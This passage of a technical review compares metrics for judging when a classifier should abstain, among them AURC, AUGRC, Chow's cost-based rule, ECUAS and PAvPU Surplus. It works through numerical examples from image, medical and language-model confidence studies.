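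Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main score and compared the methods on six image collections. Some test images resembled the training images. Others were blurred or otherwise corrupted, showed unfamiliar varieties of a known class, or belonged to classes the network had never seen. No published method beat the softmax baselines on all of these kinds of images. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did best when the images came from an entirely different context, such as house numbers given to a network trained on objects and animals, but lost that advantage when the changes were subtler.

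They also found a numerical error that had put the softmax response at a disadvantage. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so very high ones round to exactly 1, and predictions that should have different scores are tied. For one vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this affected 82% of predictions at the usual 32-bit precision. Switching to 64 bits reduced the AURC from .0035 to .00095 and raised the AUROC from .859 to .949, while accuracy stayed at 98.8%. Rounding alone could therefore explain why a newly proposed score beat this baseline in an earlier paper.

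### The area under the generalised curve

Two years later, a team led by Traub, which included Jaeger, Lüth and Bungert, criticised AURC itself. They consider selective risk suitable for one accepted prediction but not for averaging over thresholds. At low coverage, selective risk divides by very few cases, so a single confident error can dominate the area. They replace it with the generalised risk, $FC/N$, which is the share of all cases that are confident errors. The area under the generalised risk curve is the AUGRC.

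They set five requirements for any score that covers all thresholds. It should depend on both accuracy and ranking, and improve whenever one of them improves while the other stays the same. It should reflect how many swaps separate the ranking from the ideal order. It should work with any confidence score, and with measures of error other than right or wrong. AUROC ignores accuracy. The Brier score, which averages the squared error of predicted probabilities, also improves with calibration and requires confidence scores that are probabilities. AURC doesn't always improve when the ranking does, as a small change to the ten predictions shows.

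| Positions of the three errors | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 10 (the original example) | .714 | .187 | .105 |
| 5, 6, 10 | .714 | .159 | .105 |
| 5, 6, 9 | .667 | .170 | .115 |

At the same accuracy, the ranking in the last row separates right from wrong answers less well than the original, yet its AURC is better. Traub and colleagues treat this as a flaw in AURC, though whether it is one depends on how much worse an error is when it comes with very high confidence.

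They found the same reversal between two systems on CIFAR-10. One used Deep Gamblers, a training method in which the network learns a score for abstaining, and the other used entropy over dropout runs. The Deep Gamblers system was more accurate and had the higher AUROC, but its AURC was worse because four of its 446 mistakes fell within the most confident 27% of predictions. Those four images were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the system's AURC partly measured mistakes in the dataset. Among 13 confidence scores, Deep Gamblers' score ranked eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC, while dropout entropy ranked fifth by AURC and seventh by AUGRC.

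AUGRC also has an exact relation to accuracy (acc) and AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

To see why, set the threshold at the confidence of a randomly chosen prediction, then draw another prediction at random. AUGRC is the probability that the second prediction is wrong and still gets past the threshold. There are two ways for this to happen:

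- The prediction that set the threshold was right, and the wrong one has higher confidence. The chance of drawing one right and one wrong prediction in this order is acc · (1 − acc), and the wrong one has the higher confidence with probability 1 − AUROC.
- Both predictions are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − acc)². The second has the higher confidence half the time.

In the example, this gives .286 × .7 × .3 + .5 × .09 = .060 + .045 = .105. (Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the probability that, of two random predictions, both are wrong or the wrong one has higher confidence than the right one. That probability is .21 here, so AUGRC is half of it.)

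The second term, .045, is the best AUGRC possible at this accuracy. Subtracting it leaves a quantity proportional to 1 − AUROC, which isolates the ranking as excess AURC was meant to. A random ranking gives an AUGRC of half the error rate, or .15.

Traub and colleagues tested how much the choice of metric matters by ranking the 13 confidence scores on six datasets under both AURC and AUGRC. The top three differed on five of the datasets. Both rankings were stable when they resampled the test data 500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. In the full rankings, the same scores came first, sometimes tied, under both metrics on all six standard test sets. The choice of metric would therefore often affect a judgment of where a new method stands among its rivals, even though it would not have changed which score to pick as the best.

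### The gap to an ideal classifier

Neither area explains why a model falls short of the best possible ranking. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, address this by measuring the gap in accuracy between the model and an ideal classifier at each coverage. The ideal classifier has the same overall accuracy $a$ as the model but accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. Its accuracy at coverage $c$ is 1 when $c \le a$ and $a/c$ when $c > a$. In the example, the gap is 1 − 5/6 = .167 at a coverage of .6 and .875 − .75 = .125 at .8. It is zero at full coverage, where ranking no longer matters. The area of the gap over all coverages is the excess AURC.

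Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper bound on the gap with five terms:

- noise in the data, where the input does not determine the label
- approximation error, where the model is too simple to represent the best rule
- ranking error, where the score accepts the wrong cases first
- statistical noise from a finite test set
- everything else, including imperfect training and new data that differ from the training data

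A large excess AURC does not prove that the confidence score is bad. Suppose every image in a dataset has a 70% chance of one label and a 30% chance of another, and nothing in the image shows which label it has. The best classifier is right 70% of the time, and no score can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Its AURC would be .30 on a large test set, compared with .05 for the ideal classifier, and better ranking could not reduce that difference.

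Experiments on a synthetic problem and on vision and language benchmarks confirmed that noise and limited model capacity can each produce large gaps. Temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly affected the gap, because it rarely changes the order of the predictions, and with two classes it can't change the order of a single network's predictions at all. Methods that combined several models or used richer information from inside the network reduced the gap more. Consistent with this, the ensemble in the cervical-cell study had about half the AURC of the single network, although its calibration error was higher (.034 against .025).

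The decomposition is more useful as a checklist than as an accounting of the gap, because its terms add up to an upper bound on the gap and one change to a model can affect several of them.

### Estimating the areas

A test set gives only an estimate of how a model will rank new cases. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) defines the AURC for the whole population that the test cases come from, and shows that it is an error rate that weights each error according to its rank. The usual estimator, an average of selective risks, has some bias but converges to the population value at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$ for $n$ test cases. This rate falls about sevenfold when $n$ increases from 100 to 10,000.

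To check this, they divided test sets of images and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 cases and compared each batch's estimate with the value for the full set. The estimates improved as the batches grew. Franc, Prusa and Voracek had proposed an older substitute, SELE, because it is easier to optimise, but its estimates were too low and did not reliably improve with more data. The weights are least certain for the most confident predictions, where a single error changes the AURC most.

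Choosing between two models by AUGRC takes far more labelled data than choosing by accuracy. Two models that make identical predictions have the same accuracy whatever the correct labels are, but their AUGRC can differ because one may be more confident on the cases they get wrong. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* compared models 108 times on nine datasets and found that labelling only the cases on which they disagreed was enough to settle every comparison of accuracy but none of AUGRC. In ten further tests with pretrained image classifiers, identifying the best of several confidence scores took between 68% and 91% of 10,000 labels. Accepting any score within .0005 of the best reduced this to 50–67%.

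### Why published values are hard to compare

Papers compute these areas in different ways, and the results can differ noticeably on small test sets. The ten predictions give the following values, depending on the method.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| AURC, average of the ten selective risks | .187 |
| AURC, trapezoids between coverages of .1 and 1 | .172 |
| AURC, the same trapezoids divided by the width of .9 | .191 |
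| AUGRC, trapezoids from zero coverage | .105 |
| AUGRC, average of the ten generalised risks | .120 |

Luo and colleagues use the plain average. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) moves a threshold from 0 to 1 and applies the trapezoidal rule to the resulting points, while Albzour and Lam also divide the area by the width. *Not Just How Much, But Where* uses 200 evenly spaced coverages. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports AURC and AUGRC, computed at every possible number of accepted images. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* warns that switching from trapezoids to the plain average can change which model has the best AUGRC.

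These differences shrink as the test set grows, but good models have very small areas. Albzour and Lam tested about 183 images at a time. On a test set of that size, the plain average and the undivided trapezoids would differ by nearly .003 if a model's most confident answer were wrong, which is more than the ensemble's AURC of .0022.

Tied scores cause a different problem. Model A in the stock-market example gives every prediction a confidence of .95, so moving the threshold yields only one usable point, at full coverage. The trapezoid rule needs at least two points with different coverages, so the area comes out as zero unless the software extends the curve to zero coverage. Zero is the best possible result, even though identical scores can't separate correct predictions from errors. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* avoids this by averaging over all possible orders of the tied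 cases.

Researchers also differ in how they combine results from several tests. Albzour and Lam split their data into five parts and tested on each in turn. Averaged over the five tests, the AURC was .0045 for the single network and .0022 for the ensemble. Pooling all the predictions into one ranking gave .0072 and .0020. Pooling increased the ensemble's advantage from a factor of about two to more than three, partly because it mixed confidence scores that were on slightly different scales.

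Raw areas also depend on the dataset and the model's accuracy. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) follows an earlier proposal to rescale AURC so that the ideal ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The ten-prediction example scores .52 on this scale. Rescaling makes results from different datasets easier to compare, provided that the actual and ideal areas are calculated the same way. At an accuracy $a$ of 70%, the ideal area is .065 when averaged over ten cases, but the formula for an unlimited number of cases, $(1-a) + a\ln a$, gives .050. Subtracting the formula's value from the AURC of .187 would raise the excess over the ideal from .122 to .136 with no change in the model.

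## Putting a price on each outcome

The area under a curve summarises a ranking, but a hospital that uses a classifier has to decide, for each image, whether to accept the prediction or pay for a second opinion. Tables and curves are useful to the hospital only as far as they improve those decisions. The decision-theoretic approach is therefore to assign a cost to each outcome and choose the system with the lowest total cost.

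The usual scheme has one adjustable number, the abstention cost $c$. A correct answer costs 0, a wrong answer costs 1, and an abstention costs $c$ whether or not the withheld prediction was right. If a missed diagnosis is as bad as twenty extra readings by a radiologist, $c$ is 1/20. The abstention cost also has to include any errors made after the case is flagged. If a review costs .05 and the reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, $c$ is .05 + .20 = .25.

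### Chow's rule

Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, trace this approach to a 1957 paper on character recognition by C. K. Chow, who returned to the subject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The rule takes one line to derive. If a prediction has probability $p$ of being correct, answering costs $1-p$ on average and abstaining costs $c$, so the model should abstain when

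$$1 - p > c$$

and answer otherwise. The threshold of .75 in the ten-prediction example is therefore the right one for $c = .25$, provided that the confidence scores are accurate probabilities.

A user with one fixed price can manage with less than that, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates. With two classes and $c = .2$, the model should answer whenever one class has a probability above .8, and it makes no difference whether the figure is .88 or .96. (With two classes and $c$ at .5 or more, it should never abstain, because the likelier class always has at least an even chance.)

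Chow's rule also settles the earlier disagreement between confidence scores over two images with class probabilities (.60, .39, .01) and (.55, .23, .22). The chances of error are .40 and .45, so the highest probability ranks the images correctly, while the margin between the top two classes ranks them in the wrong order. This holds only if every error is equally bad. Estienne and colleagues show that the right score depends on the loss. For the logarithmic loss, which is $-\log$ of the probability the model gave to the true class, the right score is entropy. Even then, the model's own entropy is guaranteed to be the right score only if its probabilities are accurate. Otherwise, *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that the best decision also depends on how far the model's probabilities diverge from the true ones.

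Chow's 1970 paper adds a surprising result, that the error rate follows from the abstention rate alone. Suppose a user lowers the tolerated chance of error from 21% to 20%, and the model abstains on 100 more cases. Each of them had about a 20% chance of being wrong, so about 20 confident errors disappear. Adding up such steps gives the share of confident errors at any threshold, without a single correct label. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates the result as an integral, which in terms of coverage is

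$$\frac{FC}{N} = \int_0^{t} s \, d\,\text{coverage}(s)$$

where $t$ is the highest chance of error at which the model still answers.

This too depends on accurate probabilities. In the ten-prediction example, the confidence scores imply 0.54 expected errors among the six answered cases and 2.18 among all ten, but the actual counts are 1 and 3.

According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice. The paper describes an alternative to Chow's rule that uses a ROC curve to pick the thresholds with the lowest total cost. The two methods are equivalent in theory, but earlier studies found that the alternative worked better on real datasets. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors,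 and proposes several thresholds related to the classes.

### The cost of a table

The four cells are enough to calculate the total cost:

$$\text{cost} = FC + c\,(TU + FU)$$

For the ten predictions, the cost depends on the price and on how many cases the model answers.

| Cases answered | Confident errors | Flags | Cost at c = .1 | Cost at c = .25 | Cost at c = .5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
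| 6 | 1 | 4 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 1.30 | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Answering two cases gives the lowest loss when $c$ is below .2, seven when it is between .2 and .5, and nine when it is between .5 and 1. Answering six never gives the lowest loss, although Chow's rule recommends it at $c = .25$ if the user treats the confidence scores as accurate probabilities. Answering the seventh case as well reduces the loss because that prediction, with a confidence of .70, happened to be right.

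A model that never flags anything gets every error wrong with confidence, so it costs $FC + TU$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$FC + c\,(TU + FU) < FC + TU, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad c < \frac{TU}{TU + FU} = \text{UPre}.$$

Uncertainty precision is therefore the break-even cost of a referral. At the threshold of .75, UPre is 2/4, and the table shows that six answers and four flags cost the same as no flags when $c = .5$. Flagging would cost 2.6 instead of 3 at $c = .4$, and 3.4 at $c = .6$.

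In the chest X-ray study, the plain ensemble flagged 33 images, five of which it had misclassified, for a UPre of .15. Flagging is worthwhile here if one error is worse than 6.6 extra readings. A low UPre limits how much a hospital should spend on each referral, however accurate the model is.

A model with a higher UPre is not necessarily better. The ensemble with dropout had a higher UPre (.19) than the plain ensemble, partly because it made nine errors instead of six, so there were more errors to flag. With the reconstructed counts, the ensemble with dropout costs $2 + 36c$ and the plain ensemble costs $1 + 33c$, which is lower at any price $c$.

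The break-even price also explains why referrals in the skin-lesion study by Mobiny and colleagues helped with a simulated dermatologist but not with a simulated beginner. The network's referral rate, overall accuracy and accuracy when certain imply a UPre, and therefore a break-even price, of about .38. The beginner was wrong 40% of the time, so each referral cost at least .40, just above break-even. The dermatologist was wrong 20% of the time, so each referral cost .20 before the fee, well below break-even.

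### Comparing two tables without knowing the price

In *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015) accept that a known cost function is the ideal measure for a given problem. They doubt that anyone can design one for every problem, and ask how much a user can conclude without one. Some systems must also repeat a heavy computation for each threshold, so even drawing a full curve is impractical.

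They want any measure to depend on the share of cases rejected, and to rank two rejectors correctly whenever one is better regardless of cost. The measure should reach its maximum when the system flags every error and nothing else, and its minimum when the system flags every correct prediction and no errors. They propose three measures that meet these requirements.

| Measure | Formula | Ten-prediction example |
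|---|---|---|
| Nonrejected accuracy | TC/(TC + FC) | 5/6 = .83 |
| Classification quality | (TC + TU)/N | 7/10 = .70 |
| Rejection quality | (TU/FU) ÷ (all errors/all correct answers) | (2/2) ÷ (3/7) = 2.33 |

Nonrejected accuracy is one minus the selective risk, and classification quality is the same as UAcc. Rejection quality is the odds that a flagged prediction is wrong divided by the odds that any prediction is wrong. It is 3.7 for the X-ray ensemble, so flagged predictions were more likely to be wrong than predictions overall, even though most of them were correct.

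Only classification quality has a unique best case. The other two measures also reach their maximum in situations a user might not want. The model in the example has perfect nonrejected accuracy if it answers only two cases. If it flags only the prediction at .51, its rejection quality is infinite, although two confident errors remain.

Condessa and colleagues identify three situations in which one rejector beats another at any abstention cost between 0 and 1, given the same underlying classifier:

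- Both reject the same number of cases, and one keeps more correct answers.
- Both keep the same number of correct answers, and one rejects more cases, which must be errors.
- Both keep the same number of errors, and one rejects fewer cases, so it keeps more correct answers.

The cost formula shows why. Since the number of flags is $N - TC - FC$,

$$\text{cost} = cN + (1-c)\,FC - c\,TC.$$

Increasing the number of confident correct answers can only lower the total cost, and increasing the number of confident errors can only raise it. So if one table has at least as many confident correct answers as another and at most as many confident errors, its cost is equal or lower whatever prices are chosen. For example, answering seven of the ten cases is better than answering six because it adds a correct answer and still produces only one error.

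If one table has fewer confident errors but also fewer confident correct answers, the choice depends on the price. Let table 1 flag more cases than table 0, and write $F$ for the number of flags. The two cost the same at

$$c^* = \frac{FC_0 - FC_1}{F_1 - F_0},$$

the number of confident errors removed per extra flag. Going from six answers to two removes one error with four extra flags, so it pays only if $c$ is below .25. When table 0 has no flags at all, $c^*$ is UPre.

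Condessa and colleagues express the same quantity through "relative optimality", $\beta$, which is 1 if all the extra flags fall on errors and −1 if they all fall on correct answers. The break-even price is $(\beta + 1)/2$. In the example above, $\beta$ is −0.5.

They also prove that nonrejected accuracy, classification quality and the rejected share together determine the whole table. In their example, a classifier rejects 20% of cases and has a nonrejected accuracy of 62.5% and a classification quality of 65%. Per 100 cases, it must have 50 confident correct answers, 30 confident errors, 15 flagged errors and 5 flagged correct answers. Its rejection quality is 3.67. Its UPre is .75, so rejecting these cases is worthwhile if each rejection is considered at most three quarters as bad as an error.

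### A map with pixels left blank

The companion paper *Robust Hyperspectral Image Classification with Rejection Fields* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) applied the measures to aerial images that record a hundred or more wavelengths per pixel. In one image, of farmland in Indiana, the classifier labels each pixel as one of 16 classes, mostly crops. It was right 73.5% of the time without rejection. Rejecting the 14.7% of pixels it was least confident about raised accuracy on the rest to 80.9%, with a classification quality of 79.2%. The break-even price is .69.

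Condessa and colleagues say such a system makes as many correct decisions as a classifier that labels every pixel and is right 79.2% of the time, but the costs of the two generally differ. Per 1,000 pixels, the classifier without rejection makes 208 errors, while the system with rejection makes 163 and leaves 147 pixels blank. They cost the same only if a blank pixel costs .31 times as much as an error. If somebody has to visit the field to fill in each blank, the classifier without rejection could easily be better.

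Condessa and colleagues also compared two uses for 50 extra labelled pixels. Adding them to the 480 training pixels raised accuracy from 84.2% to 86.5%. Using them to choose how many pixels to reject gave a classification quality of 87.0% and an accuracy of 91.2% on the remaining 87% of pixels. They judged the second use better, but under the cost formula it is better only if the cost of a rejected pixel is below roughly 0.45.

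At a given price, rejection can be worthwhile for the whole image but not for a single class. The scene contained 46 pixels of alfalfa, and the classifier labelled 33 of them correctly before rejection. After rejection it labelled only one, incorrectly. Of the 45 pixels rejected, 12 had been errors, so the break-even price was .27 for alfalfa, compared with .69 for the whole image. Class-related thresholds like those proposed in 2000 are one way to address this.

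### Averaging over every price

Estienne and colleagues wanted a metric that does not require a fixed abstention cost but, unlike AURC, rewards confidence scores that users can read as probabilities. Their metric, ECUAS ("expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems"), is the expected cost averaged over all possible abstention costs.

Take a prediction with confidence $q$, and let $u = 1 - q$ be its stated chance of error. Chow's rule, applied to the stated figure, withholds the prediction at all prices below $u$, where it costs $c$. At higher prices the system answers, which costs 1 if the prediction is wrong and nothing if it is right. A parameter $n$ determines how much weight each price receives. With many classes, the weight is $(n+1)\,c^{\,n-1}$, and adding up the weighted costs gives

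$$\text{cost}_n = u^{n+1} + \frac{n+1}{n}\,(1 - u^n)\cdot[\text{wrong}] \quad (n > 0), \qquad \text{cost}_0 = u - \ln(u)\cdot[\text{wrong}]$$

where $[\text{wrong}]$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. ECUAS is the average over all test cases. With few classes the formula changes somewhat, because the highest probability can't fall below one divided by the number of classes, but above about 16 classes the difference is negligible.

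The result is a proper scoring rule, which means that a system can't improve its average score by stating anything other than the true probabilities. Suppose a prediction has an 80% chance of being right. If the system states a confidence of .95, it answers at abstention prices between .05 and .20, for an average cost of .20, when abstaining would have cost less. If it states .60, it abstains at prices between .20 and .40, when answering would have cost only .20 on average. At other prices, it makes the same decision as it would with .80. Misstating the confidence can therefore raise the expected cost but never lower it, and the same holds for a weighted average over prices if no weight is negative.

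A single price gives only a weak incentive to state confidence accurately. At $c = .25$, for example, confidences of .80 and .99 lead to the same decision. Averaging over all prices fixes this because any misstated confidence changes the decision at some of them.

The case $n = 1$ gives all prices equal weight and has a familiar form. A correct answer costs $(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one costs $1 + q^2$. The squared terms average to the Brier score of the confidence, and the extra 1 for each error averages to the error rate, so

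$$\text{ECUAS}_1 = \text{error rate} + \text{Brier score}.$$

The ten predictions, treated as coming from a problem with many classes, score .30 + .19 = .49.

| Prediction | Cost at n = 0 | Cost at n = 1 | Cost at n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, confidence .95 | 3.05 | 1.90 | 1.01 |
| Wrong, confidence .51 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.01 |
| Right, confidence .55 | .45 | .20 | .00 |
| Right, confidence .99 | .01 | .00 | .00 |
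| Average over all ten | .68 | .49 | .30 |

At $n = 0$, the score gives heavy weight to low prices, at which a user would refer almost any doubtful case, so it heavily penalizes an error that is not referred. The single error at .95 accounts for 45% of the total. As $n$ grows, the weight shifts to prices so high that nobody would abstain, and the score approaches the error rate.

### What changes with the weights

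Estienne and colleagues tested ECUAS on text, speech and image classifiers, before and after improving their calibration. They divided each score by the score of a naive system that always outputs the overall class frequencies, so a classifier that scores 1 is no better than the naive system. The results for two networks on CIFAR-10 show how much the weights matter.

| Network | Confidence scores | Error rate | ECUAS, n = 0 | ECUAS, n = 1 |
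|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | raw | .082 | .237 | .141 |
| VGG19 | raw | .068 | .312 | .127 |
| ResNet20 | corrected | .084 | .190 | .136 |
| VGG19 | corrected | .068 | .180 | .117 |

VGG19 is a much larger network that makes fewer errors but is overconfident. With raw scores, it is better at $n = 1$ but worse at $n = 0$. After correction, it is better at both. AURC, which ignores the scale of the scores, barely changed after the correction.

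A language model that sorted news articles scored 1.005 at $n = 0$ with raw confidence scores and .71 after the correction. With the raw scores, it was no more useful than the naive system at that weighting. Estienne and colleagues call it useless in practice for a user who may reject answers, which is fair for a user who relies on the uncorrected scores.

They then tested seven language models on question answering, with reasoning modes switched off where possible. Many wordings can express the same answer, and the theory implies that their probabilities should be added together. If a model gives "Mozart" a probability of .40, "W. A. Mozart" .35 and "Haydn" .25, the chance that its answer of Mozart is right is .75. A system that used only the .40 for the exact wording would abstain at $c = .3$ when it should answer. Earlier studies had found that grouping answers by meaning improved uncertainty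 scores, and Estienne and colleagues offer this as a theoretical explanation.

The questions came from the trivia collection TriviaQA. Every system's answer exactly matched a reference answer for 256 of the 455 questions. The team checked the other 199 by hand because TriviaQA's usual automatic marking proved unreliable. The paper gives 450 questions before faulty ones were removed and 455 after, so one figure must be wrong. The team compared three sources of confidence: the probability of the generated text, the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked if its answer is correct, and a number the model states in words. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were as follows.

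| Source of confidence | Error rate | ECUAS, n = 0 | ECUAS, n = 1 | ECUAS, n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | .064 | .213 | .121 | .064 |
| "True" or "False" | .064 | .449 | .117 | .081 |
| Stated in words | .059 | .503 | .113 | .062 |

The stated confidence ranks first at $n = 1$ and last at $n = 0$, by a wide margin. The error rates differ by about two questions, and no row contains more than 30 errors, so a few very confident mistakes determine the $n = 0$ column. The probability of the text was best for five of the seven models at $n = 0$ and for four at $n = 1$. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it was best for all seven at $n = 0$ and for four at $n = 1$.

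Marking errors also matter most at $n = 0$. With automatic marking, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored better using the probability of the text (.329) than using stated confidence (.465), but hand marking reversed the order, to .278 and .185. The stated-confidence version had about 16 fewer errors after hand marking, and the fall in its score works out at nearly 8 per error removed. A single wrong answer adds that much to the score only if its confidence is above .999. This setting therefore needs very reliable labels.

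### When nobody knows the price

The standard objection to pricing outcomes is that developers rarely know what an abstention costs, and that the cost varies between users and even between cases. Estienne and colleagues reply that the developer doesn't have to know. A system scores well on ECUAS if it works well across all prices, and each user can apply their own price to the confidence scores. A user who can't name a price can often rely on the break-even calculation. A hospital considering the X-ray ensemble only has to judge whether an error is worse than 6.6 extra readings, which is much easier than valuing an error exactly.

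With this reply, part of the judgment now lies in choosing $n$. At $n = 1$, prices between .1 and 1 receive ten times the weight of those between .01 and .1. At $n = 0$, the two ranges receive equal weight, and so does the range from .001 to .01, where one error is as bad as hundreds of reviews. Neither choice is neutral, and they favoured different networks on CIFAR-10. Estienne and colleagues recommend $n = 0$ when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. But at that setting, one error with a confidence of exactly 1 makes the average infinite unless the software imposes a cap, in which case the score depends partly on the cap.

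A user who roughly knows the price can do better than either. The general formula accepts any non-negative weights, so a clinic that expects a review to cost between a fiftieth and a tenth as much as an error can restrict the average to that range. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* avoids prices and limits the share of cases the model may reject, which suits a clinic whose main constraint is staff time.

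ECUAS also assumes that users will set the threshold from their price by Chow's rule. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that ECUAS may be the wrong score for someone who plans to find the best threshold by experiment and doesn't need confidence scores to be probabilities. In the ten-prediction example at $c = .25$, Chow's rule gives a cost of 2.00 and the best threshold found afterwards gives 1.75. ECUAS uses the first figure, even for a user who would choose the threshold that gives the second.

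## Whether the score measures uncertainty or accuracy

Researchers who compare ways of estimating uncertainty usually want to measure the quality of the estimates separately from the model's accuracy. They often use uncertainty accuracy (UAcc), which is poorly suited to this because it depends heavily on the model's accuracy.

When a model flags nothing, TU and FU are both zero and UAcc equals the accuracy $a$. Each flag then adds $1/N$ if the flagged prediction is wrong and subtracts $1/N$ if it is right:

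$$\text{UAcc} = a + \frac{TU - FU}{N}$$

Flagging therefore raises UAcc only if more than half of the flagged predictions are wrong. The chest X-ray ensemble flagged five errors and 28 correct predictions, so it scored 77.8% instead of the 95.4% it would have scored by flagging nothing. Asgharnezhad and colleagues found that UAcc peaked at thresholds close to one, where the model flags almost nothing.

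A more accurate network can have a lower UAcc. Suppose the ensemble learned to classify its five flagged errors correctly but still flagged them as uncertain. Its accuracy would rise from 95.4% to 99.2%, but its UAcc would fall to 74.0%, because flagging a correct answer lowers UAcc, whereas flagging an error raises it.

### Agreement by chance

Some predictions land in the two desired cells by luck. If a model is right with probability $a$ and a random process leaves a share $p$ of its predictions unflagged, the expected UAcc is

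$$a\,p + (1-a)(1-p).$$

The ensemble left 98 of 131 images unflagged. Flagging images at random at the same rate would have scored .954 × .748 + .046 × .252 = 72.5% on average, so flagging by entropy score added only about five points.

The phi coefficient corrects for this. It is the ordinary correlation between two columns of ones and zeros, one for whether each prediction was correct and the other for whether it was certain:

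$$\phi = \frac{TC \cdot TU - FU \cdot FC}{\sqrt{(TC+FU)(TU+FC)(TC+FC)(TU+FU)}}$$

The score is 1 if the model flags every error and nothing else, and it averages 0 if the model flags predictions at random. The ensemble scores 457/1,557, or .29. The table compares the ensemble's flags with four other ways of flagging the same 131 predictions.

| What the system flags | Flags | Errors caught | UAcc | Phi |
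|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 95.4% | undefined |
| 33 images at random (average) | 33 | 1.5 | 72.5% | 0 |
| The ensemble's own choice | 33 | 5 | 77.9% | .29 |
| All six errors and 27 correct predictions | 33 | 6 | 79.4% | .38 |
| One error and nothing else | 1 | 1 | 96.2% | .40 |

(The counts give 77.9% for the ensemble instead of the published 77.8%.)

The highest phi that any choice of 33 images could have given is .38, because there were only six errors to find, so .29 is less weak than it looks. The flags were also clearly better than random ones, which would catch five or more of the six errors only about 0.4% of the time. The last row shows a weakness of phi, since a system that flags a single error has the highest phi in the table even though it leaves five confident errors.

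### When errors become rare

Phi removes chance agreement, but it still depends on accuracy, and so does uncertainty precision (UPre), which follows from accuracy, sensitivity and specificity:

$$\text{UPre} = \frac{(1-a)\,\text{USen}}{(1-a)\,\text{USen} + a\,(1-\text{USpe})}$$

As accuracy rises, there are fewer errors to flag and more correct predictions to flag by mistake. Screening for a rare disease has the same problem because most positive results come from healthy people even when the test is good. The next table holds the ensemble's sensitivity (.833) and specificity (.776) fixed and varies only its accuracy.

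| Accuracy | UPre | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | .61 | .57 |
| 85% | .40 | .47 |
| 95.4% (actual) | .15 | .29 |
| 99% | .04 | .14 |

UAcc would stay between .78 and .79 here, but only because the ensemble's sensitivity and specificity happen to be close. If specificity were .95 and sensitivity .30, UAcc would rise from .76 to .94 over the same range.

### PAvPU Surplus

In *Re-thinking Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, Ma, Rai and colleagues (2024) identified three limitations of PAvPU, the version of UAcc that Mukhoti and Gal computed on patches of street photographs. They also tried to remove the influence of accuracy from PAvPU.

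The first objection is that a patch counts as accurate if its top class is right, whereas entropy depends on the probabilities of all the classes. Ma and colleagues suggest also checking whether the true class is among the top few. This objection matters less to a user who acts only on the top class.

Ma and colleagues also object to using one threshold for every class. Networks are much less certain about rare classes than common ones, so a single threshold tends to mark roads and buildings as certain and small or rare objects as uncertain. PAvPU then counts a pedestrian patch marked as uncertain as a good outcome if the network mislabelled it and a bad one if the network labelled it correctly. An engineer who chose networks by PAvPU could therefore end up with one that is worse at recognising pedestrians, which Ma and colleagues describe as potentially dangerous.

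The remaining limitation is the dependence on accuracy, including chance agreement. Their remedy, PAvPU Surplus, starts from the idea that a useful flag should make the unflagged predictions more accurate than the predictions as a whole. The X-ray ensemble can illustrate the calculation:

1. Subtract overall accuracy from accuracy among the certain predictions: 97/98 − 125/131 = .0356.
2. Multiply by the share of certain predictions, 98/131. The result, .0266, is the covariance between being correct and being certain.
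3. Divide by the standard deviation of correctness, $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$, which is .209 here. This gives .127.
4. Do the same for errors among the uncertain predictions. The result is always identical, so the Surplus is twice .127, or .25.

Twice the covariance is also the gap between the actual UAcc and the UAcc expected from random flags, so the whole calculation reduces to

$$\text{Surplus} = \frac{\text{UAcc} - \text{UAcc from random flags}}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}} = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\phi.$$

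The Surplus equals phi when the model flags half of its predictions and is smaller otherwise. Ma and colleagues keep the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ because an uncertainty score that almost never changes may correlate well with correctness and still be useless, as it warns too seldom or too often. The system that flags one error and nothing else supports their reasoning. Its phi is higher than the ensemble's (.40 against .29), but its Surplus is lower (.07 against .25).

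They divide by the standard deviation because errors are harder to find when they are rare. The division corrects for only part of the effect. Writing the Surplus in terms of sensitivity and specificity shows what remains:

$$\text{Surplus} = 2\sqrt{a(1-a)}\,(\text{USen} + \text{USpe} - 1)$$

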